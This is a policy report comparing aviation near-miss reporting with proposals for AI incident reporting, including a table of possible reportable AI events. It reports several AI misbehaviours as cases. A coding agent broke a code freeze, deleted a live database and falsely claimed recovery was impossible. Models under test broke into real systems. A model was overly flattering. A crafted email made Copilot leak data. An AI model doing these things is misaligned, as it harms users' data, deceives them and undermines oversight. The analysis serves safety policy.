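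Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that customers trust aviation because the government records accidents and knows how safe flying is per mile. Without comparable figures for AI, people will blame the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. Near misses would be little help with such figures, because their number depends heavily on who chooses to report. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) advises governments that they can start with AI security incidents, which is also a deliberately narrow beginning.

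None of these arguments removes the delay caused by requiring reports only after harm occurs. That delay is easiest to justify when the harm is small or reversible, and much harder to justify for the catastrophes that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent, since the first reportable event might be the catastrophe.

### Where the views part

One disagreement is over whether near-miss reporting prevents accidents, as the mandatory and voluntary proposals both assume. *AI Incident Reporting*, a regulatory review on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits ASRS with drastically reducing the fatality rate in US aviation around the time of its launch. If better aircraft and training explain most of that fall, supporters of either proposal would need more modest evidence, such as particular faults that were reported and then fixed.

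Whether anyone can list dangerous AI events in advance matters mainly to those who want a legal duty to report them, because a company cannot fairly be punished for failing to report an event it had no way to recognise as reportable. A voluntary system can manage without a list because it can accept whatever a reporter thinks worth sending, as Article 5 of the EU aviation regulation allows.

Supporters of a duty expect companies to stay silent if the law lets them, while supporters of a voluntary channel expect people to hide their mistakes if a regulator will read about them. Even a legal duty may not produce the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions. A good safety culture does not guarantee reports either. Antonio Cortés, a safety specialist quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, observes that a voluntary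 report is ultimately an individual decision, even in organisations with mature safety systems.

Automatic records could make near-miss reporting depend less on honesty. Airlines now analyse data from every flight and can spot when runway approaches are becoming riskier before a landing accident happens, according to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025). Dixon and Frase recommend exploring automated data collection for AI. But someone would still have to decide which entries in an AI company's logs were near misses, and usually only the company could see them.

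Finally, the views differ on whether any authority could act on the reports. The case for limiting the duty to realised harm is strongest here, because Europe's aviation authorities made so little use of the reports they collected under the old directive. But a harm-based duty might not keep the workload small for long. The OECD's database recorded almost 50% more AI incidents in October 2025 than in April, according to Bloomberg Government. If the harms themselves keep increasing at a similar rate, an authority could fall behind even without near-miss reports.

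## Whether near-miss reporting has made flying safer

The European Commission's 2021 evaluation of Regulation 376/2014 is the most direct official test of whether near-miss reporting prevents accidents. It contains good evidence that the regulation produced more reports, but much weaker evidence that those reports prevented accidents.

### What the Commission found

The European Commission hired consultants to estimate what would have happened without the regulation. They used an interrupted time series analysis, projecting the pre-regulation trend from 2009 to 2015 forward to 2019 and allowing for traffic and other background conditions. They treated the gap between this forecast and the actual figures as the regulation's effect.

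The difference between the actual and forecast figures was clearest in the number of reports. The European Central Repository received just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019. Growing traffic would have produced some of that increase anyway, but the number rose well above the forecast. The reports were also about 10% more complete than the consultants would have expected without the regulation.

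Some of the increase may reflect states uploading more of the reports they received, rather than more reporting. Before the regulation, some states kept reports out of the repository because they feared that others would use the data to compare them. The regulation gave states 30 days to transfer each report from their national database. Reports of a kind that airlines had always sent to their national authority could therefore appear in the European figures for the first time. The repository's total grew from 1,125,264 reports at the end of 2014 to 2,548,578 in 2019, an average of about 285,000 a year. That is more than the yearly figures for 2015 and 2019 would suggest, so states may also have been adding older reports. However, the two sets of figures come from different sources and might not match.

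The accident rate fell too, from 3.5 accidents per million flights before the regulation to 1.3 afterwards. But it had been falling since 2014, and the regulation did not apply until November 2015.

The Commission wrote that "no firm conclusions can be drawn" about whether the regulation had reduced accidents and deaths. It still concluded that the regulation had contributed "to some extent" to the lower accident rate, because better reports and the action that follows them should make flying safer. This reasoning is weakest on the action, since the Commission saw no improvement in analysis and follow-up, and fewer than half of the participants at an industry workshop had taken preventive or corrective action as a result of analysing reports. *Aviation safety* (2021), a European Commission news article for the public, presents the contribution to safety as a finding, which is more than the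 evidence supports.

The consultants also valued the regulation's benefits at €66.48 million for 2015 to 2019, or 1.14 times its costs. Benefits an eighth lower would not have covered the costs, though the Commission described the result as considerably more benefit than cost. Only 17 respondents completed the questionnaire on costs and benefits. Any value placed on prevented accidents would also be as uncertain as the number prevented.

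### Why the effect is hard to isolate

An interrupted time series cannot separate a law's effect from the effects of other changes at about the same time. During those years, airlines were also replacing older aircraft, and regulators were revising training and certification rules. The rate of fatal accidents had been low and roughly level since 2004, which left little room for a visible improvement.

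The Commission could not tell whether companies' corrective actions came from the new regulation or from separate EU rules on safety management, which already required many companies to collect and analyse reports. Accident investigators also propose fixes. AIN's *EASA* (2026), an aviation trade press article, reports that EASA received 39 safety recommendations in 2025, many about strengthening aircraft systems and standards. The 21 changes at Zurich after the 2011 near miss are a similar case, since investigators had studied that event in detail.

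Even inside EASA, it is difficult to trace a fix back to a report. Poralla (2026), in *Introduction to Occurrence Reporting*, explains how the agency identifies "safety issues", weaknesses that affect European aviation as a whole and can realistically be reduced. Current examples include pilots' inappropriate control inputs and the increased presence of wildlife at airports during the COVID pandemic. Occurrence reports are only one source of evidence. Others include investigators' recommendations, inspections, foreign authorities and a programme that analyses large sets of aviation data. A single occurrence does not necessarily create a new safety issue. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it means few fixes will be traceable to a single report.

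Fatal accidents are also too rare to show whether near-miss reporting has made flying safer. European operators had none in 7.3 million flights in 2023, according to AviationPros' *EASA Publishes Annual Safety Review 2024* (2024). They had three in 2024, which killed three people, according to AIN's *European Fatal Air Accidents Rise with Traffic Levels* (2025). That increase doesn't show that reporting became less effective.

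When fatal accidents are few, their number can halve by chance after a reporting law takes effect. Suppose fifteen happen over ten years and the law takes effect halfway through. If the accidents were spread at random over the ten years, there would be ten or more before the law and five or fewer after it about 15% of the time.

Deaths are an even less stable measure, because one crash can kill more people than several safe years combined. *ICAO Analysis Reveals Major Priorities for Air Transport Safety* (Masson, 2026) reports ICAO figures showing that airlines worldwide had fewer accidents in 2025 than in 2024, but more deaths.

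### Heinrich's triangle and its critics

If accident figures cannot show whether near-miss reporting has made flying safer, the case for it depends more on its premise that minor events warn of major ones. That idea goes back to Heinrich, the safety writer whose pyramid the Commission borrowed. He concluded from about 50,000 incidents that there were 29 minor injuries and 300 events without injury for every major injury. Later writers drew the stronger conclusion that minor and major events share causes, and that removing the causes of minor events will therefore also prevent major ones.

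Critics dispute both Heinrich's ratio and the lesson drawn from it. His original data are not available, so nobody can check his figures. Yorio and Moore (2018) review the later research in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle* and find it mixed. A study of health care found no fixed ratio, while several others found a proportional relationship. Researchers also disagreed about whether severe and minor incidents had the same causes. One critic, Manuele, argued that deaths and severe injuries often happen without warning from earlier minor incidents.

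The danger is that a company will focus on its most frequent incidents rather than its most serious risks. An airline could halve the number of dents baggage carts make in its aircraft and report a large fall in incidents, yet be no safer from a runway collision. Michael Taubitz, a consultant quoted in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, called Heinrich's views a "constraint" on people trying to prevent rare but severe accidents.

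Yorio and Moore tested the premise on 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012. US mines must report certain dangerous events, including roof falls, fires and hoisting equipment failures, even if nobody is hurt. They calculated whether a mine's events in one year predicted a death there in the next. In the table, a figure of 1.10 means each additional event was associated with 10% higher odds of a death the next year.

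| Event in the previous year | Number reported | Odds of a fatal year, each type alone | Odds after allowing for hours worked and the other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

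All four types of event predicted deaths when taken alone, but mines where people work more hours have more events of every type, and more deaths. Once Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked and for the other types of event, the less serious injuries no longer predicted deaths. Events without injury still did, though weakly. On these figures, ten more of them in a year would raise the odds of a death in the next by about 22%. A roof fall that hits nobody may be a better warning than a cut hand, presumably because it could easily have killed someone.

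The models in the table did not separate deep coal mines from gravel pits, so part of the link may exist only because some kinds of mine are more dangerous than others. Mines also reported more than four times as many lost-time injuries as events without injury, so the counts do not form a triangle. This is probably because the law requires mines to report only a short list of harmless events.

Yorio and Moore studied mining rather than aviation, and they tested whether incidents predict deaths, not whether reporting incidents prevents deaths. Still, their results help to show what the EU's duty needs to work. Some of the events on the list must share causes with crashes, and analysts must pick those events out. The duty doesn't need a fixed ratio, or for every minor event to matter. The European risk classification should help analysts pick out the right events, because it scores an event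 by the accident it could have become.

### More danger or more candour

As with the near misses in NASA's database, a rise in reports can mean that flying has become more dangerous or that people have become more willing to report. EASA treats the number of reports as an indicator of changes in safety culture, which favours the second explanation. Changes in record-keeping can also distort trends. Europe's rate of serious aviation incidents peaked in 2016, but the Commission attributed the peak to changes in classification rather than a real increase.

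Bird strikes in the United States allow a better test, because a strike that damages an aircraft is harder to overlook than a harmless one. The FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025) counts 22,372 reported strikes in 2024, most of them with birds. That was 14% more than in 2023, although traffic grew by only 3 or 4%. The share of reported strikes that caused damage fell from 18% in 1995 to 4% in 2024.

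The average weight of the birds in the reports fell by 64% from 2000 to 2024, even though most large species had become more numerous. The FAA concludes that people now report small birds they would once have ignored, and this seems right. But the rate of damaging strikes did rise at general aviation airports, which mainly serve private flying, and among aircraft flying above 1,500 feet at airports certificated for passenger service.

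### How many events go unreported

To estimate how many events go unreported, researchers need a second count to compare with the official one, such as an airport's own record of dead birds on its runways. Bird strikes in the United States are one of the few kinds of event with several such estimates. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (1999), fewer than 20% of strikes at three major airports were reported to the FAA. Richard Dolbeer, a wildlife specialist who wrote a report for the FAA, later estimated that the share of strikes reported rose from 42% in 2004–2008 to 47% in 2009–2013 (Avionics Today, 2015).

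Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* gives a much higher figure, citing Dolbeer's 2015 work for an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA. The 47% estimate covered both commercial and general aviation airports, so the two figures could both be right. Commercial aircraft accounted for 85% of reported strikes in 2024. If their share was similar in 2009 to 2013, the two figures together imply that private and other general aviation pilots reported only about one strike in eight. The two estimates may also count different kinds of strike. Either way, the 91% figure is a poor guide to how many aviation safety problems get reported.

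Bird strikes are also unusually easy to report, because they leave remains and several people may notice them. In 2024, the FAA received more than one type of report for 16% of strikes. Controllers and other air traffic staff reported through their own mandatory system, so the figures do not come from voluntary reports alone. Errors that leave no trace, such as a mechanic fitting the wrong bolt and correcting it an hour later, are probably reported much less often.

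The European Commission could not establish whether people reported all the relevant occurrences, and it relied largely on opinion. In its survey, 45 of 71 respondents believed that the system collected every occurrence that endangered safety or could have. National authorities thought the resulting picture of risk was adequate, although they accepted that some events probably went unreported. Industry representatives, who presumably know more about what their colleagues leave out, were less satisfied.

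Dolbeer concluded that the United States did not need to make wildlife-strike reporting mandatory, because the existing reports were enough to follow national trends, according to AIN (2015). This is a good argument for common events, since an authority needs only a reasonably steady sample to tell whether bird strikes are increasing. But to learn of a rare fault that could destroy an aircraft, the authority needs the one report that describes it, and a system that collects 47% of events might easily miss that report.

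### Harmless strikes that led to a fix

Most of the bird strikes in the FAA's database did no damage, but each one helps show which species fly near an airport, at what height and in which season. The Smithsonian Institution identifies many of the birds from their remains. The species matters because heavier birds are more likely to cause damage. Among the 33 species aircraft hit most often, each additional 100 grams of average body weight was associated with an increase of about one percentage point in the risk of damage. If harmless strikes show that geese cross a runway every autumn, the airport can drain the pond that attracts them before one goes into an engine.

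Every US airport certificated for passenger service has assessed its wildlife hazards and drawn up a plan to manage them. Since 2009, the FAA has allocated over $400 million to such projects, including perimeter fences. The rate of damaging wildlife strikes below 1,500 feet has stayed stable at those airports since 2000, even though the combined population of 36 large bird species grew by 62% between 1990 and 2018. The FAA thinks the plans and projects are probably the reason.

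At the same airports, the rate increased at heights above 1,500 feet, where fences and drained ponds have the least effect. This contrast is more persuasive than the Commission's before-and-after comparison, because better-built aircraft or better-trained crews should have helped at both heights. It is not conclusive, since birds may also have changed where they fly. Reports of harmless strikes may not explain all of the improvement lower down. The FAA counts its spending starting from a famous accident in January 2009, which probably did more to make the money available than any report of a harmless strike. The reports then helped airports decide how to use the money.

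### A warning that did not prevent a crash

In that accident, a US Airways Airbus A320 with 155 people on board took Canada geese into both engines shortly after leaving New York, and the crew landed it on the Hudson River. In August 2019, a Ural Airlines Airbus A321 with 234 people on board took gulls into both engines during take-off near Moscow and landed in a cornfield. All 389 people survived. Aviation classes both events as accidents rather than near misses because the aircraft were beyond repair, but like near misses, they gave warning of a danger, in this case that a flock of birds could disable both engines at once. By 2022, only 3% of turbine-powered transport aircraft in the United States had more than two engines.

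On 29 December 2024, a Boeing 737-800 approaching Muan in South Korea sucked ducks into both engines. The crash killed 179 of the 181 people on board. It may well have had other causes too, as most crashes do, but poor reporting of the danger from birds can hardly have been one of them, because the two earlier events were famous around the world.

The difficulty was finding a remedy, so another hundred reports of double engine strikes might have changed nothing at Muan. The FAA still describes several promising measures as long-term goals, including using bird-detecting radar and migration forecasts to manage air traffic, and fitting aircraft with lights that birds can see more easily. Before the Air France crash of 2009, by contrast, reports had pointed to a part that airlines could replace.

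### What a legislator could infer for AI

The aviation evidence is good reason to expect that a reporting law will bring in more reports. The cost in Europe was modest. The industry spent about €15.3 million in 2018, and national authorities and EASA together spent about €8.4 million a year, so each report cost very roughly €80. An AI company would probably pay more per report at first, because it would have to build ways to notice near misses, whereas airlines already had them.

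Aviation provides no figure for the harm that near-miss reporting has prevented, so the European evidence could not support a promise that such reporting would cut AI accidents by, say, a quarter. The benefit might be larger for AI than it was for aviation, because the aviation industry had already learned the easier lessons from decades of crash investigations. It might also be smaller, because developers may not know why a model misbehaved or how to stop it from doing so again, whereas engineers can usually replace a faulty aircraft part.

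Dolbeer's reasoning about bird strikes would apply to the most common AI failures. Voluntary reports might be enough to show whether software that sorts emergency calls was making more mistakes each year. They would be a weaker safeguard against a rare failure that could kill many people, because the company with the crucial report might choose not to send it.

Regulation 376/2014 took effect throughout the EU on the same day, so there was no member state without it to use for comparison. Legislators could make an AI law easier to evaluate by staggering when its duties begin. If a reporting duty applied to recruitment software two years before credit scoring, for example, researchers could compare the two fields. They would need to know how often people used each system, just as the FAA knows how many aircraft take off and land. They would also need a measure of harm that did not depend on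 the reports.

Such a comparison could not measure protection against catastrophes that have never happened. A legislator would instead have to check whether each warning led a company to fix something.

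## Whether dangerous AI events can be listed in advance

Aviation professionals usually know which events to report, because the European Commission lists them. A similar list for general-purpose AI would be harder to write, since people use the same model to write code, screen job applicants and ask for medical advice.

### What the aviation list depends on

Many entries on the aviation list refer to a limit or procedure that somebody set before the flight. An airliner's flight manual contains approved operating limits, and its airline sets criteria for a stable approach to the runway. Instruments show the crew the aircraft's speed and height, and a recorder stores them. The European Commission also made recurring problems with the quality of flight recordings reportable, presumably because investigators depend on them.

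Pilots and controllers also share a vocabulary, so "runway incursion" means much the same across the EU. The list reflects decades of accidents and incidents, with many entries arranged "according to experience".

Some entries have no numerical threshold. Where no minimum distance between aircraft applies, controllers must report "inadequate separation", meaning that the aircraft seemed to pass too close for pilots to keep them safely apart. A list can therefore leave room for judgement, at least by trained people.

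General-purpose AI has no equivalent of the flight manual. Developers publish usage policies and customers choose what an agent may access, but no regulator certifies a safe operating range for a coding agent. Procedures also vary. One company may require a person to approve every deletion, while another lets the agent proceed. Agents also combine tools, data sources and other agents as they work. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing.

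AI comes closest to aviation in its records. A full log can contain everything an agent read, the reasoning it generated and every command it sent, which is more than a flight recorder captures about a pilot. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers keep such logs, together with records of changes to the system and of the tools the agent used. Investigators could then test three kinds of explanation:

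- system factors, such as poor training data
- contextual factors, such as malicious text on a web page
- "cognitive errors", such as overlooking an important input

The agent's own written reasoning is weaker evidence, because it does not always match the process that produced the action.

But these records may not last. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, according to Ezell and colleagues, and Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act's logging rules do not specify what the logs must show about an agent's tools or memory, and that six months may pass before anyone recognises an attack that builds up slowly.

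Even a complete log does not show which entries are dangerous. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

There are several taxonomies of AI incidents. CSET's sorts them by harm, another sorts them by the system's goals, methods and technical failures, and two from MIT sort them by cause and by type of risk, respectively. The AI Incident Database hosts all of these, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of them to the whole database. They think several taxonomies can be useful because people can use each to answer a different question. A legal definition is different because it determines who must report.

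Past AI accidents are also poorly documented. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyses 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose founders modelled it on aviation. Richards, Benn and Zilka accept that the database's media reports generally lack the technical detail developers would need to avoid repeating a mistake. One exception is the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. A researcher identified 24 sources of risk in that case, largely because official investigators had published their findings.

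Public records contain very few accidental near misses. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events, most of them involving AI agents. In 92 of these the system failed without an attacker, and only five of those 92 had no real consequences for anyone. Far more near misses must have happened, but companies have little reason to publicise them, so anyone drafting a list of dangerous AI events would have few examples to work from.

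### Five possible entries

The table pairs five types of aviation entry with their nearest AI equivalents. The AI wording is illustrative and does not come from any law.

| Type | Aviation example | Possible AI entry |
|---|---|---|
| Limit exceeded | An aircraft exceeds a limit in its flight manual | An agent acts beyond the permissions it was given |
| Protection activated | The stick shaker warns of a stall | A safeguard stops an agent's destructive action at the last moment |
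| Redundancy lost | A backup system fails in flight | A safety filter or monitoring system stops working while the product stays in use |
| Wrong configuration | A crew attempts take-off with the wrong settings | A company releases a model with the wrong safeguards |
| Design defect | An engineer finds a flaw that may make an aircraft type unsafe | Someone finds a dangerous flaw in a model that many products use |

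The entry on permissions is the closest to an aviation limit, because software can often check whether an agent was entitled to open a file or use an account. The company using the agent could see a breach in its logs, and so could the developer if it hosts the agent. Two companies would probably agree that an agent committed a breach if it got around an access control, but they might well disagree if it had access and ignored an instruction not to use it. The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a similar trigger, a model acting without a user's request.

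This entry would miss harm that an agent does within its permissions. For example, an agent allowed to delete any file can delete the wrong one. Worse, a company could have fewer events to report if it gave its agents wider access, even though Ezell and colleagues list excessive access to tools among the causes of incidents.

If companies had to report every action that a safeguard stops, as they would under Dixon and Frase's definition of a near miss, there would be too many reports. A legal duty would need a narrower entry, such as an irreversible action stopped by the last automatic safeguard. The company running the safeguard could observe such an event. Companies would still classify similar events differently, because the last safeguard at one company might be the second of five at another. The entry would also omit errors that people catch, including the misranked heart attack that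 the dispatcher noticed.

These first two entries would at least produce information that is now scarce. Kumar and colleagues left agents' tool privileges and safeguard performance out of their statistics because public sources covered them too poorly.

A filter or monitor that stops working is easier to recognise. The company running it should know when it failed and for how long, so a law could set a threshold of, say, one hour. Companies would agree that a complete outage counts as a failure, but would agree less readily about a filter that still runs but misses a new kind of attack. The entry's main weakness is that a company with no monitoring would have no monitoring failures to report. A legislator could require certain safeguards, or tie the reporting duty to the safeguards a company has said it relies on, as the proposal for a "national security case" would.

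A developer can detect a release with the wrong safeguards by comparing the released version with the one it approved. Two companies with written release specifications would probably reach the same answer, but a company without one would have little to check its answer against. In May 2025, a change to the standing instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A list entry for releases with the wrong safeguards would cover that case if xAI had not approved the change, but it would not cover a bad decision that the company carried out as planned.

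Outside researchers often find design flaws before the developer does. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, leak confidential data without the user clicking on anything in the message. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. Kumar and colleagues classify the case as a demonstrated capability rather than realised harm because nobody had documented harm to a customer, but it would still belong on an aviation-style list.

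Companies would probably agree about a flaw of this kind, because the security industry already gives such flaws shared reference numbers. They would agree less about general weaknesses, such as the false statements that all language models sometimes make, because it is not obvious when these become a reportable defect.

### The deletion of SaaStr's database

In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for software companies. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had spent nine days building an app on Replit, a platform whose agent writes software from instructions in ordinary language. According to SaaStr, the database contained 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and given eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept changing code and, after some database queries returned no results,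 ran the commands that deleted the data.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback function that covered database changes. In SaaStr's view, the false information nearly prevented the recovery.

The agent broke an explicit instruction, but Replit's platform could not enforce a freeze, and the agent had direct access to the live database. It therefore exceeded its permissions only if they are defined by instructions as well as technical access. Under that definition, the first unauthorised change during the freeze was already a near miss, before the deletion.

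Some of the other entries fit the incident better than others. No safeguard stopped the deletion, and no backup barrier failed, because the most important one, separate databases for development and live data, had never existed at Replit. This design defect also affected other customers, and a report about it before July could have been the most useful of all.

The five entries also don't cover the agent's false statement about recovery. Aviation's list includes faults in indicating systems that mislead the crew, and the agent's statement had a similar effect. An AI list should probably have an entry for systems that give wrong information about their own actions or how to reverse them.

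Aviation's risk scheme would also need changes. It bases severity on how many people an accident could have killed, so the loss of a company's data would get the lowest score. Its measure of how close an event came to an accident would work better. In SaaStr's case, the instruction had failed, nothing separated the two kinds of data, and only the rollback prevented a permanent loss.

None of the European or American AI reporting duties applied in July 2025, and they probably would not cover the same event today. Coding tools are not among the AI Act's listed high-risk uses, and the recovery of the data makes it hard to argue that property was seriously harmed. California's law covers deception only when a frontier model deceives its own developer, whereas this agent misinformed a customer. The misinformation may not have been deception, because the agent had no access to Replit's internal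 documentation on rollbacks.

Kumar and colleagues treat the event as real data loss, but it could also be called a near miss because the data was recovered. That choice could decide whether anyone has to report the event under a law based on harm. It would matter much less under an aviation-style list, because the unauthorised command would be reportable whatever happened to the data.

Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive announced separate development and live databases, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Replit's documentation now describes the separate databases. Replit made these changes because of public embarrassment, without a reporting law, but that pressure depended on the customer having an audience. A report might also have helped other companies, since SaaStr believed that no platform of this kind could enforce a true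 code freeze.

### Behaviour seen only in testing

Some AI tests affect real systems outside the test environment. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available.

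Events like these are easier to list because an event is no longer just a test once a model affects somebody else's systems, and that criterion could be written into a list. Noticing such events may be harder than classifying them. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not detected anything. In OpenAI's case, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to the broadcaster KQED. A deadline of 72 hours from awareness does little to speed up reporting if an event goes unnoticed for three months.

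Dangerous behaviour that stays inside a sealed test is harder to deal with. Developers design many tests to provoke it, so a duty to report every instance would burden the companies that test most. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats a flaw as a hazard until somebody exposes the system to an outside environment. An incident can follow only after that exposure. On this view, a sealed test normally reveals a hazard rather than a near miss.

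Aviation law does require maintenance staff to report some findings from maintenance tests, such as a significant malfunction of a safety-critical system. These tests cover equipment that may already be flying, so a similar rule for AI could require companies to report a test result if the model defeats a safeguard that they also rely on in a released product. This would exclude most routine failures and include the ones that matter to current users. It would miss dangerous abilities in unreleased models, and companies could dispute whether the safeguard in the test was the same as the one in the product.

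### Harms with no visible moment of danger

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI later suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, might have combined to cause the problem. Such a model could reinforce someone's delusion over several weeks without any single reply looking dangerous, so there may be no identifiable moment of danger like the one when two aircraft almost collide.

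Discrimination can be just as hard to see. When recruitment software rejects a qualified woman, the decision may look like any other rejection, and the pattern may appear only when someone compares thousands of decisions. Kumar and colleagues' registry would miss most such cases because it excludes bias audits and non-generative systems that decide eligibility or rank people. Reporting forms are also poorly suited to these cases. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template asks for an incident's end date without defining it, so it could mean the date the company fixed the system or the date the harm stopped.

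Aviation's list includes a few gradual conditions, such as crew fatigue that could affect safety. Pilots may notice their own fatigue, but job applicants can't notice bias in an AI screening system the same way, because they don't see one another's results. An AI list would therefore have to rely on measurements. A company might have to report when its monthly check shows that the gap between two groups' rejection rates exceeds an agreed margin, or when a measure of flattery rises above the level set before release.

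This would create a limit where none existed, but only for harms that somebody had thought to measure. The law would also have to specify the measurement, because otherwise companies could report fewer problems simply by checking less. A gap in rejection rates doesn't prove discrimination, since the applicants may differ in relevant ways. For most harms of this kind, regular audits and a complaints channel would probably work better than a duty to report events.

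### One fault across millions of uses

Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. The events in Anthropic's review, for example, could be counted as six runs, three incidents or one misconfiguration. The intrusion at Hugging Face involved "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune (2026), which is too many to report separately.

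A hypothetical calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose people use a coding agent five million times a day, and a fault makes it try to delete a live database once in every 100,000 uses. That makes 50 attempts a day. Safeguards stop 49 of them and one succeeds. If the fault lasts a year, and each report costs the €80 or so that an aviation report costs, the two ways of counting compare as follows:

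| | One report per event | One report per fault, with monthly updates |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses covered | 17,885 | 17,885 |
| Successful deletions covered | 365 | 365 |
| Reports and updates | 18,250 | 13 |
| Approximate cost | €1.46 million | €1,040 |

Sixteen such faults would produce about 292,000 reports a year if each event were reported separately, roughly as many as the European Central Repository received from all of European aviation in 2019.

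Reporting by fault is more manageable, but a single report could conceal the scale of the problem, so it would need to include the number of events, the number of uses and the share that got past the safeguards. Somebody also has to establish that the events have the same cause. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example of two autonomous vehicle crashes that a crude taxonomy might treat as identical, although one involved unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. A company that put both under one report might fix the first fault and leave the second. It would also have an incentive to combine them, because reporting fewer faults makes it look better.

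A sensible compromise would be to require a prompt report of the first event and let the company group later ones under it. The company would have to file a new report if it found a different cause, or if an event got past a safeguard that had previously held. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that would support this, in which the authority numbers the first report and later reports cite that number.

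Kumar and colleagues already apply similar rules. They merge several accounts of the same event, which reduced 602 candidates to 487 records, and they count a whole campaign of attacks as one event. But if attackers exploit a flaw after someone has disclosed it, the attacks can receive a separate record. That rule would also suit a reporting law, because it separates the warning from the harm that followed.

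### Starting with a short list

Supporters of a reporting duty can reply that the first list need not be complete. The EU's 2003 directive listed reportable aviation events, and the Commission wrote a new list in 2015 and has amended it since. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI.

A first AI list could contain the events that companies are most likely to agree on. These would include an agent getting around an access control, a complete failure of a required safeguard, and a serious flaw in a widely used model. Regulators could leave out actions that a safeguard stops until they know which of them indicate real danger. In the meantime, companies could voluntarily report events not on the list, which would help regulators decide what to add.

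The comparison with aviation makes this plan look somewhat better than it is, because aviation's first lists followed decades of accident investigation. An early AI list would rely more on developers' tests, which also have gaps. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. The tests covered only three of the registry's twelve categories of attack surface, and every test involved an attacker. A list based on those tests would have omitted the deletion of SaaStr's database, which involved no attacker.

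Frequent revision also makes it harder for authorities to compare this year's reports with last year's, because the categories may have changed. A taxonomy based on particular technologies becomes outdated especially quickly. Sidhu and colleagues observe that under one written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, most incidents would now be classified as "other". Entries that describe a function should last longer. "Loss of redundancy of a system" applies equally to hydraulic and electronic controls, and "acts beyond its permissions" could still apply to later generations of AI agents.

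The more serious risk is that the first catastrophic failure will be of a kind nobody listed. Aviation's broad entry on human performance exists partly to cover unexpected events, and an AI list could include a similar entry for any event that might have led to a catastrophe. Fining a company for overlooking an event under such a vague entry would be unfair, so a legislator could require the report but penalise only companies that recognised the danger and concealed it.

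## Who would report AI near misses, and what would protect them

A company can report a near miss only if someone notices it and tells the right colleague. Regulation 376/2014 therefore puts the duty to report on individuals first, many of them licensed, and then on their employers. The AI Act and the American state laws put it on companies alone, so a warning about an AI system can go no further than one manager without any employee breaking a reporting rule.

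Two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing, months before its models broke into Hugging Face, according to a letter that twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives addressed to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dated 29 October 2026. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers took this exchange from The New York Times. An airline that received a comparable warning through its voluntary reporting system would have had to forward it to the authority if it might involve a safety risk, but no AI law clearly required OpenAI to do the same.

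### Matching the roles

Most aviation roles have a rough counterpart in AI, but none of the matches is close.

| Aviation | Nearest AI role | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft designer or manufacturer | Model developer | Often runs the model itself and can change it overnight |
| Airline | Deployer | Needs no operating certificate and may have no safety staff |
| Pilot | Employee who supervises the system, or an ordinary user | May have no training in how the system fails |
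| Mechanic | Engineer who configures and updates the system | Has no licence and no standard release procedure |
| Air traffic controller | Staff who monitor how people use the system | Usually work for the developer, not for a separate service |

After delivering an aircraft, a manufacturer relies largely on airlines to learn how it performs. An AI developer that hosts its own model processes every request on its own servers, so it is also partly an operator. But if the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, it may learn less about later failures than an aircraft manufacturer would.

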